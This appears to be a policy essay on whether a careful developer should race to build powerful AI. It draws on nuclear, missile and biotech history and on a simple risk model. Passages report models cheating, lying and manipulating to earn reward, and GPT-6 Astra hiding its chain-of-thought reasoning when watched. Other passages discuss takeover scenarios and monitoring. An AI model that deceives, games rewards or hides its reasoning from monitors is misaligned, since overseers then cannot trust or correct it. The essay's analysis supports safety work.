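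In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, argues that this mistake brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. He thinks the United States would have struggled to justify the bomb project in peacetime, since it took 0.4% of national income in its peak year. Walker also thinks there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 without the German threat. How much later the bomb would have come is guesswork, though, especially since Britain had its own plans for one.

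The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, also helped the next rival. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the war, and Belfield attributes that speed to spying on the project. He speculates that countries might have had a better chance of agreeing on international control if the first bomb had come after Stalin's death in 1953.

### The project outlives its reason

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he couldn't accept this as final while reports of German uranium supplies remained unexplained, and nobody could show him that there was no hidden project.

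Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of Allied scientists and intelligence officers who followed the armies into Europe to seize German laboratories, papers and physicists. In November 1944, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the spring of 1945, by which time the Allies had captured the German scientists and their materials.

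Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left the Manhattan Project in December 1944. He told The Independent that he had started work on the bomb "precisely so that it should not be used", meaning that it would deter Hitler from using one. In his 1985 memoir, excerpted as *Rotblat Account*, he says that his whole purpose for being there disappeared when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project. Officials forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

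Rotblat also describes why others stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. According to Rotblat, these groups together were a minority, and most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

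Rotblat's departure was probably less simple than his memoir suggests. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues the project partly pushed Rotblat out. He was still a Polish citizen, and the head of the British team had diplomatic reasons to send home people who weren't British. Rotblat was also slow to act on his doubts. In a 1998 interview, quoted in the comments on Wellerstein's post, he said he had realised soon after arriving that Germany could hardly match the American effort. He stayed for most of the year in case the Germans found a shortcut.

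Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested their bomb in July and in August dropped two on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme. By then the project had a new purpose, as well as money, factories and thousands of staff. Szilard and about 70 other scientists signed a petition asking President Truman to hold the bomb back unless Japan refused to surrender, but the Secretary of State kept it from reaching him.

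The careful developer in the inevitability argument could end up in the same position. Suppose a company starts building powerful AI only because it fears a careless rival, and the rival then gives up. By then the company will have investors, employees and customers, and it can nearly always say that some other rival might be hiding, so losing its reason for starting would not make it stop.

### The missile gap

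The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. In November, an American advisory panel produced the Gaither Report, which warned of a "missile gap". In the summer of 1958, Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, began working at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force.

Ellsberg's memoir, which Belfield quotes at length, describes the secret forecasts he read at RAND. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and possibly as early as 1959. A force that large might have destroyed most American bombers before they could take off. Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks trying to prevent such an attack. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, didn't join RAND's generous pension plan, because they doubted they would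 live to collect from it.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country was turning missiles out "like sausages", and American analysts believed him. In 1961, a new intelligence estimate that drew on satellite photographs put the Soviet force at four ICBMs, all at one site. The United States had about 40.

The Soviet Union could have built far more missiles in the years after its first test, so Ellsberg also concluded that its leaders had chosen not to seek the ability to disarm the United States. RAND's analysts had been wrong about Soviet intentions as well as the missile count.

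The correction did little to slow the American build-up, and the government classified the new estimate above Top Secret. In October 1961, a senior defence official announced in a speech that America was ahead. Belfield thinks the speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. He also treats the largest nuclear test in history, nine days after the speech, as part of the Soviet response, but Khrushchev had announced the test before the speech. Belfield estimates that the false alarm brought ICBM stockpiling forward by around five years.

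One reader of Belfield's essay objected that his argument relies on hindsight. If the physicists' fears had been correct, staying out could have given Hitler the only atomic bombs. Belfield agrees that the physicists were arguably right to join, given what they knew. He criticizes governments for doing too little to find out whether they were in a race, and for not stopping when they learned that they weren't.

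### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme supports the other side. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them, but then secretly ran what Belfield calls the largest bioweapons programme in history.

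Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the programme had existed. The convention had no inspections that might have exposed it earlier.

So a rival can sign a ban, see the other side comply, and still continue the banned work, as the Soviet Union did. Anyone who expects other AI companies or countries to stop because one pauses has to explain why they wouldn't do the same.

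But the Soviet planners also acted on a version of the inevitability argument. They thought the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed it would cheat, so they cheated too. Belfield counts this as another mistaken race, because the American programme had ended. The United States couldn't prove that it had stopped, so its restraint did little to reassure anyone in Moscow who expected deceit.

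The case also doesn't show that Americans would have been safer if they had kept their biological weapons. Stocks of anthrax don't protect anyone from somebody else's anthrax, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it could safely stop alone. AI companies and governments usually assume that they can't, because they expect a rival with better AI to gain an advantage that nothing else would offset.

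### Technologies that people left alone

Molecular biologists paused some of their own work in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA, and some worried about creating new diseases. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as adding new toxin genes or tumour virus DNA to bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. They continued to rule out the most dangerous ones.

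The pause lasted about seven months, covered only some experiments and didn't stop the technology. Within a decade, companies were selling human insulin made by engineered bacteria. The researchers could all agree to wait because the field was small and they expected to restart soon. So the pause is a good precedent for a short halt while people develop safety rules, but not for giving up a technology permanently.

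Restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Many countries then banned cloning people, and there has been no verified birth of a human clone since. However, there has been little temptation to break these bans, because few people want a clone, early attempts would probably produce many miscarriages and sick children, and no army or company would gain much from succeeding.

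Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to produce children until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

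One person broke the norm within three years, as defenders of the inevitability argument can fairly point out, but his work didn't start a race. No laboratory announced that it had to catch up with him, and China tightened its laws instead of defending its lead. People who say "someone will do it" often assume that everyone else must then follow, which didn't happen here.

Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists technologies that people delayed or abandoned even though many at the time thought them inevitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological "death dust" weapons. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a 10-gigaton bomb that nobody built. States considered or began 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which ended without a weapon. Maas says his wider survey has about 160 candidate cases, many of which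 need more study.

Many cases of delayed or abandoned technologies are weak evidence against the claim that a rival will build the technology first. Some inventors in England neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, so the delay was hardly a decision about risk. Most of the abandoned nuclear programmes belonged to countries that would not have been the first to get the bomb, and some of those countries were protected by an ally with nuclear weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons even though all the others gave up their programmes, so restraint by most developers doesn't refute the inevitability argument.

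AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, looking for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, project researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied nuclear power, geoengineering (altering the climate on purpose) and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, which is comparable to the sums people expect from AI. But much of the benefit of a cooler planet would go to countries other than the one that paid for it, whereas an AI company can charge its customers.

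In one respect, powerful AI should be easier to resist than the technologies that AI Impacts studies. An uncontrollable system would endanger its own builders, so self-interest would be enough to make them stop if they believed in the danger.

### The effect of choosing cases

Examples chosen because the race was mistaken can't show how often races are mistaken. A reader of Belfield's essay raised this problem, noting that both of his main cases point the same way. Belfield conceded that he had not tried to measure how often such fears are wrong. He wanted to give people, especially AI researchers who know little history, a reason to check such fears.

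Countries do not always overestimate their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take about ten years to build an atomic bomb, and it took four. Belfield suggests that intelligence may have been correct in the race to build Dreadnought battleships in the early 1900s. He suspects that overestimates are more common, because military organisations get more money when the enemy looks strong, but nobody has counted the cases.

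Lists of abandoned technologies have a similar problem. Maas thinks they are too short, because people remember weapons that exist and forget ones that were never built. When people do notice such a case, they tend to assume the technology would never have worked. This bias is real, but secrecy creates an opposite one by making failed bans look successful. A historian listing successful bans in 1985 might have included biological weapons, although the Soviet programme was then running at full strength.

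Because of these biases, we can't use the cases to calculate the probability that a feared rival is real or that a ban will hold. They are more useful for identifying the conditions that made each outcome possible, and AI differs from nearly all of them in those conditions.

### How AI compares

| Technology | Money to be made before the feared result | What a newcomer needed | What outsiders could see |
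|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1940s | Almost none | Uranium, vast factories, tens of thousands of workers | Very little until armies arrived |
| ICBMs, 1950s | Almost none | Missile factories and launch sites | Launch sites, once satellites flew |
| Biological weapons, 1970s | None | Laboratories and production plants that could pass as civilian | Very little |
| Recombinant DNA, 1970s | Little at first, a great deal later | An ordinary biology laboratory | Published results |
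| Germline editing, 2010s | Little | A small team and a fertility clinic | Little until He announced it |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | A great deal at every stage | Huge computing clusters, or a stolen copy of a finished model | Large data centres, but not what runs in them |

The biggest difference between AI and these earlier cases is that AI companies can sell each model while they develop the next, whereas nobody could sell a partly built atomic bomb. Maas found that countries and companies gave up a technology more easily when it took many steps to build, the payoff was uncertain and none of the steps made money. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work or if the public disliked it. He judged in 2022 that these features were missing or weaker in AI. Most Americans now want AI development to slow down, but the other features are still missing.

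The money also makes the race between companies hard to dismiss as an illusion, so a company that believes its competitors are building powerful AI isn't repeating Szilard's mistake. Belfield described a national "sprint" to AGI as spending about $84 billion a year, the same share of American income as the Manhattan Project at its peak. Anthropic alone now spends at nearly half that rate on computing and infrastructure, and it has several close rivals.

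An American government that fears China could be repeating this mistake. Chinese companies plainly make capable models, but that doesn't prove that Beijing is rushing to build a superintelligence regardless of the consequences, just as having good physicists didn't prove that Germany had a bomb project. Belfield suggests looking for direct evidence, such as top researchers who stop publishing, unusual government spending and large concentrations of computing power. *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, an article he co-wrote, uses the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that doesn't suit a country's security situation.

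AI is also easier to copy than a bomb. Soviet spies brought home bomb designs, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A thief who copied a finished AI model would need only the chips to run it. A careful developer that builds first can therefore end up supplying its rivals, even if it never publishes anything.

A halt to AI would be harder to verify than a halt to missile building, but easier than a halt to biological weapons. Inspectors can find the largest data centres, but they can't tell from outside whether the chips are training a dangerous system or serving customers. The Soviet case suggests that a ban on AI without inspections would not catch a determined cheat or reassure an honest rival.

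Inspectors enforcing a ban on uncontrollable AI would also have to catch violations while developers are still building the system, because there may be no chance to respond afterwards. The rules on germline editing survived He Jiankui's violation because his experiment affected three children and the authorities could punish him afterwards.

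## How safe must the first builder's own system be?

A careful developer that builds first needs a system that leaves the world in less danger than if the developer had stayed out, but the system doesn't have to be perfectly safe. A small model can show how demanding this requirement is. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

The model starts with three probabilities:

- *a* is the chance that a rival builds a dangerous system if the careful developer stays out.
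- *r* is the chance that the rival's system, once built, causes a catastrophe.
- *s* is the chance that the careful developer's own system causes one if it builds first.

### A model of the choice

If the developer stays out, the risk is a × r. If building first would block the rival completely and racing would not speed anything up, the only remaining risk would be s, the risk from the developer's own system. Building first would then lower the risk only if s is smaller than a × r.

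With a = 0.9 and r = 0.5, s has to be below 0.45. If the rival has only an even chance of building a dangerous system, so that a = 0.5, s has to be below 0.25. A developer whose system has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe meets the first limit but not the second, although its system is safer than the rival's in both cases. In the second case, the developer is certain to create a danger, to prevent the rival from building a dangerous system that it might never have built anyway. A developer that overestimates its rival, as the Manhattan Project's leaders overestimated Germany, will therefore accept too much risk from its own system.

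The safer system may also give only partial protection. Let d be the share of the rival's catastrophes that it averts when it works. As in the earlier example of a careful company and its careless rival, the risk of building first is then s + (1 − s) × (1 − d) × a × r. With s = 0.25 and a × r = 0.45, building first helps only if:

0.25 + 0.75 × (1 − d) × 0.45 < 0.45

So 1 − d must be below 0.20 ÷ 0.3375, or about 0.59, which means d must be above about 0.41. A safer developer needs less protection. If s is 0.10, d only has to exceed 0.14, but if s is 0.40, d has to exceed 0.81.

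The developer also can't be sure of finishing first. The table assumes that it has a 40% chance, and that if it loses, the world faces the same risk from the rival as before. The last two rows add a race effect, in which one more competitor makes everyone hurry, raising s from 0.25 to 0.35 and r from 0.5 to 0.65.

| What the developer does | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.45 |
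| Is certain to finish first, and blocks the rival | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Has a 40% chance of finishing first, and blocks the rival if it does | 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.45 | 0.37 |
| The same, with a race effect | 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.65 | 0.49 |
| The same, with a race effect and d = 0.6 | 0.4 × (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.585) + 0.6 × 0.585 | 0.55 |

Without a race effect, the chance of finishing first changes only the size of the benefit. Even a developer with a 5% chance would lower the total risk slightly by joining. With a race effect, everyone bears the extra risk whether or not the careful developer wins. In the fourth row, joining raises the total risk even though the developer's own risk, at 0.35, is below the original threshold of 0.45 and far below the rival's. The developer would need more than a 57% chance of finishing first for joining to be worthwhile.

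### What the published estimates describe

Several well-known people have published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. These estimates are for different events under different conditions, so a reader could easily use one for the wrong probability in the model.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's overall estimate of 25% from an exchange about what to do if no global pause happens. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Alexander uses the name for a position he opposes, that people who fear AI catastrophe should stop building AI whatever their rivals do. Alexander calls a global pause Plan A. In Plan C, his fallback, careful companies use a lead over their rivals to make AI safe. He gave "a really good Plan C+" a better than 90% chance of working.

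That would put s below 0.10, which easily passes both tests. But Alexander said he started from his 25% and reasoned that a really good Plan C would be a much better world than he expects, so the risk in it is probably a little less than half as high. This is a rough adjustment to an overall impression, and a little less than half of 25% is closer to 12% than to 10%.

The estimate also depends on the plan going very well. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, opposes Plan C and breaks it into four steps in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026).

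1. The careful companies race to widen their lead over the others.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They turn all their effort to making one system as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

Any of these steps can fail. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a technical plan for this kind of scenario, assumes that a responsible company is in the lead and that its leadership will make very large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. The second step also needs an agreement. Alexander accepts some risk that the careful companies will fail to reach one, in a reply to Buterin that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*.

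The third step leaves a company holding a dangerous system that it hasn't yet made safe. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training AI on human feedback, worries that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen during the delay. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying there is "a good chance" of this. The company would then lose the lead it was using to make the system safe.

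A company deciding today whether to race has to include cases where the plan goes badly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everything goes as Alexander hopes, with a 10% risk, and a 50% chance that the company rushes out a system with a 50% risk. Then s is 0.30, which passes the test when a is 0.9 but not when a is 0.5. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted even the favourable case, telling Alexander he found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

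In lectures published in November 2026, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as quickly and as easily as they can. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, but his definition doesn't require it. He hopes the real probability is much lower, because people won't build AI as fast as they can, but thinks the risk remains "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies. He also warns that any figure is a subjective opinion, because no model or set of comparable cases can supply a number.

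Christiano's coin flip looks most like r, the risk from a careless rival, but it applies equally to a careful developer that builds as quickly and easily as possible. If that is the only way to be first, s is also about 0.5, and the developer fails even the easier test.

Another figure from Christiano is about capability. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel summarised him as seeing a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, there could be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This is relevant to a, the chance that somebody builds a dangerous system, but a system that could overthrow the government wouldn't necessarily do it.

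Evan Hubinger, who is responsible for making Anthropic's systems safe, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than one in ten, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. Extinction is narrower than the AI takeover Christiano discusses, since people might survive a takeover. Hubinger's figure also appears to be a forecast for the whole world, with Anthropic and its rivals all building AI, so it isn't an estimate of the danger from Anthropic's own system or of the danger if Anthropic stayed out.

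To test premise 2, we would need the same person to estimate the probability of the same event both if the careful developer builds and if it doesn't. None of these figures is part of such a pair. Comparing Alexander's 10% with Christiano's 50%, for example, would make racing look very safe, but the gap comes partly from their different views about AI in general and their different definitions of disaster.

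### What would make the careful system safer

The premise holds only if s is well below r, yet careful and careless companies train their models in much the same way. Christiano argues that these methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. A careful company starts with the same problem as its rivals, so its advantage has to come from how it responds, such as by monitoring its models, testing them for longer and delaying release when something looks wrong.

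Developers can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. This is useful only if the working reflects how the model reaches its answer. Hindustan Times reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can fill its working with unrelated text, such as a plan to focus on a calm visual scene, and then answer the question correctly. In tests of whether it would take destructive actions when pushed, it hid much of its thinking, especially when it had information that somebody was watching. Tomek Korbak, who works on safety at OpenAI, called the trend deeply worrying. A developer that sincerely cares about safety could still misjudge s, because its best tool for monitoring the model is becoming less reliable.

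OpenAI is working on an alternative called "confessions". During training, it rewards a model for achieving the goal and, separately, for telling the truth about how it did so. Even if the model cheats, admitting it should be the easiest way to earn the second reward. In tests, the confessions were overwhelmingly truthful, even when the model had broken the rules. That is encouraging, but a system capable of a takeover might have more to gain from lying than these models had.

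More time can also lower s. Anthropic's Dario Amodei all but admitted that the summer's hacking incidents were avoidable. In one case, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation, but a contractor had left them connected to the real internet. Amodei wants a slower pace so that companies can spend more on avoiding such mistakes. If he is right, a company that hurries to finish first gives up some of the care that was supposed to make its system safer.

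To align more powerful systems, the leading companies mostly plan to fix today's problems and then have AI do the rest of the research. In *The Curve Bends You*, Mowshowitz reports that some people think this plan has a solid chance of working, with perhaps a 10% risk of killing everyone. Others think it is "probably suicidal", because AI could make mistakes in work that is very hard to check, and each generation of systems could magnify those mistakes.

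Elsewhere, Mowshowitz explains how somebody could reasonably put the risk at 90% or more. The strategy might fail even if a company carries it out well. The companies might carry it out badly, which he thinks likely judging by their performance so far. And even if they solve alignment, people might use the resulting AI in ways that lead to disaster. If each of these three stages has an 80% chance of going right, given that the earlier ones did, the plan has a 51% chance of success and s is 0.49, which fails both tests. Each stage would need a chance of nearly 97% for the plan to have a 90% chance of success.

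### If nobody can control such a system

Some people argue that no amount of care will make s low. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concludes that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He notes that computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before investing in a solution, but he knows of no proof or rigorous argument that this one is. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because a solution to that would also work in easier cases. Like Yudkowsky in 2001, he thinks safety would have to come from the system's own motives, because isolating it or adding an off switch would work only temporarily at best.

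The lack of a proof that AI can be controlled doesn't prove that control is impossible. Yampolskiy himself quotes Yudkowsky's warning that "nobody can build a Friendly AI" is a claim about every possible design for a mind, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the problem is solvable but nobody will solve it in time.

Yampolskiy's standard is also much higher than the model's. He concludes that people can make AI safer but not completely safe, and that for threats to human existence "there is no such thing as partial safety". In the model, a developer going first only needs s to be below a × r, which can be well above zero. If the only choice were between a 20% risk and a 45% risk, partial safety would be worth having.

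His point is stronger over a long period. A system with a 2% chance of catastrophic failure each year has about a 45% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, which uses up all of the more generous allowance. Slightly imperfect control is therefore enough only if it keeps improving, or if people need the dangerous system only briefly.

A developer could try to avoid Yampolskiy's worst case by building a system strong enough to offer protection but too weak to escape control. He accepts that some kinds of control may be possible in some situations. But he expects people will eventually have to face the worst case, so a weaker system would only postpone the problem.

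Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a bleaker practical conclusion, which is also the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky argues, as Mowshowitz describes it, that alignment requires hitting a very precise target on the first try while avoiding many ways to fail, and that if AI does the alignment research, it will miss something essential. On this view, control may be possible in principle, but a company in a race has almost no chance of achieving it.

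Researchers can't settle this by measuring how often superintelligent systems fail, because none exist. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the book's argument to stress-test methods for judging whether a system is safe enough to deploy. For an ordinary system, developers can often support that judgment with direct measurements. For a superintelligent one, it may have to rest on structural and theoretical arguments. So a first builder that claims a low s is relying on theory as much as people who say s is close to 1.

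If the pessimists are right that the builder's care makes hardly any difference, s is about the same as r. Premise 2 then fails, and being first gains nothing. If every such system is certain to be fatal, r and s are both 1. With a = 0.9, not building one leaves a 10% chance that nobody does and everyone survives, while building first leaves no chance. Even if a rival is certain to build one later, building first only means that everyone dies sooner.

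### What "a worse one" could mean

People sometimes defend building first by saying that somebody else would build a worse system. They have to explain what "worse" means, because a second system can't harm anyone if the first has already killed everyone.

The rival's system could be more likely than the careful company's to cause a catastrophe, meaning that s is lower than r, which the pessimists deny. Or it could cause a bigger catastrophe. Christiano's definition of takeover allows for this, since some takeovers would leave survivors and others wouldn't. But the defender would then need a reason to expect the careful company's system, once out of control, to do less harm than the rival's.

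Some outcomes could be worse than extinction. Yampolskiy points out that discussions of AI often treat extinction as the worst case and overlook suffering on an enormous scale, or deliberately malevolent systems. Someone who feared that a rival would build such a system might accept a high risk of extinction to prevent it. To justify that choice, they would need evidence about that particular rival and some reason to think that an AI that had escaped its makers' control would still prevent the suffering.

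Often, though, people mean that the rival has worse values. Hindustan Times describes a popular post on the Chinese app WeChat, supposedly by an engineer at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which compares Anthropic creating superintelligence to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Americans who fear Chinese AI have much the same worry in reverse. A builder's values matter a great deal if the builder can control its system, but a system nobody can control won't carry out the wishes of Anthropic, DeepSeek or either government. In that case, who builds it is no longer a reason to race.

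### The climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, present an argument that making AI safer can make its eventual failure worse. They offer it as a puzzle because the argument seems sound but its conclusion is implausible. If the argument is sound, a careful developer could lower the chance of an early accident and still raise the expected harm.

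In one thought experiment, you are watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With it she would climb higher, but she would still fall. A fall from higher up might kill her instead of breaking a few bones, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. The philosophers define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
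2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. If doing something is expected to make things worse than not doing it, we shouldn't do it.

The argument doesn't apply to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

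Suppose a failure in the first year would do one unit of damage, and the potential damage grows by 20% a year. If the system has a 50% chance of failing each year it runs, the expected damage from its first failure is 1.25 units. Safety work that halves the yearly chance to 25% doubles the expected damage to 2.5 units, because the system usually runs longer and becomes more powerful before it fails.

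The natural reply is to reject the first premise, because safety measures may improve faster than the danger grows, so that the failure never happens. In the same example, suppose researchers have a 20% chance of finding a permanent solution in each year the system survives. The extra safety work then lowers the expected damage from 0.96 units to 0.89, so it is worth doing. This holds only if the yearly chance of a solution is above about 17%, or above 50% if the potential damage doubles every year instead.

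Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so quickly. All safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits their reliability. Near-perfect safety also requires very fine control, while a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. Even if protective and destructive abilities grow at the same rate on average, one will sometimes get ahead of the other, and when both are very powerful, a brief imbalance could be disastrous. These are reasons to expect slow progress, but they don't show that failure is certain. Yudkowsky's warning about declaring a problem impossible applies here too.

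Others might accept that a failure will happen and try to limit the damage, as a safety net would for the climber. This reply rejects the second premise. The philosophers answer that harm is usually harder to undo than to prevent, and that nobody can bring back the dead. Measures to limit damage can also delay a failure until AI is more powerful. But the philosophers concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, since the climber could use them both to climb and to catch herself when she slips. So their argument doesn't rule out safety measures that reduce the damage from a failure by more than the extra power increases it.

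A third group of replies concerns what happens after the first failure. A climber who breaks her ankle may learn more than one who only bruises it, so a bigger first failure could teach people to prevent the next. Cappelen and colleagues respond that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. That response fails if the first fall changes how people climb afterwards or persuades them to give up climbing. Cappelen and colleagues call it naive to think people would give up, but admit that they have no decisive argument against that possibility.

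They also consider someone who thinks the final disaster is inevitable. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first attack will then be the larger one on the town. In the same way, smaller AI accidents are worth preventing even if a great one is unavoidable. The philosophers reply that nobody can be so certain of the great one, and that preventing small accidents might bring it sooner by making AI look safe and attracting investment.

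There is also a limit to how much damage a failure can do, and the philosophers acknowledge that with such a limit, their argument applies only until a fall becomes fatal. Above that height, climbing further can't make the fall any worse, and the climber at least lives longer. So the argument is strongest against safety work that prevents survivable accidents while AI grows powerful enough to cause ones that nobody survives.

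That is a real danger for a careful developer. Its safety work may fix the small failures that would have alarmed the public, and allow it to build and sell more powerful systems. But a careless developer can't use the argument as an excuse, because the third premise applies only to safety measures that help AI become more powerful before it fails. Tests that lead a developer to stop, or rules that limit how powerful its systems can become, are more like persuading the climber to come down. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that anyone who accepts their argument might favour restrictions on hardware or a ban on some kinds of AI research.

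## Would a controllable system protect against an uncontrollable one built later?

Suppose the careful company builds a system that is both powerful and controllable. Its rivals still have their chips, staff and reasons to build, and a few months later one of them may finish a system that nobody can control. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd argues that if developers learn to make AGI follow its owner's intentions but nobody uses it to stop other developers, he expects a growing number of AGIs that can improve themselves.

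The number of uncontrolled systems matters because protection has to work against every one of them. If each system independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe despite the defenders' efforts, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40% with ten systems and 92% with fifty.

The careful company could use its system to strengthen the world's defences, speed up alignment research for everyone, prove that control is possible, monitor and limit other AI systems, or prevent anyone else from building one. How much protection the system provides (the share called *d* in the earlier model) depends on which of these it can do.

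### Stronger defences

An AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. In autumn 2026, frontier systems found serious vulnerabilities in some of the internet's core infrastructure. Some people call the disclosure of these vulnerabilities "Black October". Dean Ball, in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, describes it as part of an urgent effort to improve software security worldwide. He expects AI to reach another capability of this kind soon, followed by another rush to use it for good before malicious people use it for harm.

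A lead of months helps because it lets a company search for software flaws before anyone else has an equally good tool. But PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, notes in *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* that attackers need only one vulnerability while defenders have to find them all. Installing patches also takes longer than attacking. Many hospitals and factories run old software for years, so attackers can exploit a flaw long after a fix is published.

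Biological attacks are harder to defend against. The FAQ page *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* points out that AI could help someone engineer a new pathogen, or help others identify it and develop a vaccine faster. But designing a vaccine is often the quick part. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only those few days. To save months, it would also have to speed up trials, manufacturing and distribution.

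Vitalik Buterin is more hopeful about defence. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he criticises a widely read scenario in which one leading AI gains almost godlike economic and destructive powers. He objects that everyone else's defences stay roughly the same in the scenario despite rapid technological progress, which should also improve defences outside the leading company. He acknowledges that his arguments are stronger if powerful AI takes longer to arrive.

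In a comment on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, made before he had read it, Yudkowsky criticised people who place great hope in gradual progress keeping defensive AI ahead. Gradual progress makes it more likely that good defensive tools will exist in time, but somebody also has to pay for and install them.

### Can one attacker beat many defenders?

An uncontrolled system would probably face many controlled ones. Whether it could do more damage than they could prevent depends on what is often called the offence–defence balance. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* argues that the most important misconception about this balance is that a single one applies everywhere. Defenders can send the same software patch to a billion computers almost for free, but vaccinating a billion people takes a separate dose for each person. So being outnumbered might defeat an attacker in one domain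 and barely matter in another.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* also finds that the balance varies, but says defenders are at a disadvantage everywhere because they have to obey the law and an uncontrolled AI doesn't. An attacker that wins in any single domain sufficient for a takeover can then break the rest of the defence. The post recommends a "Swiss cheese" strategy of several layers, each with holes that the others may cover. It still judges the overall balance uncertain, so an existential threat could remain even if researchers had solved alignment.

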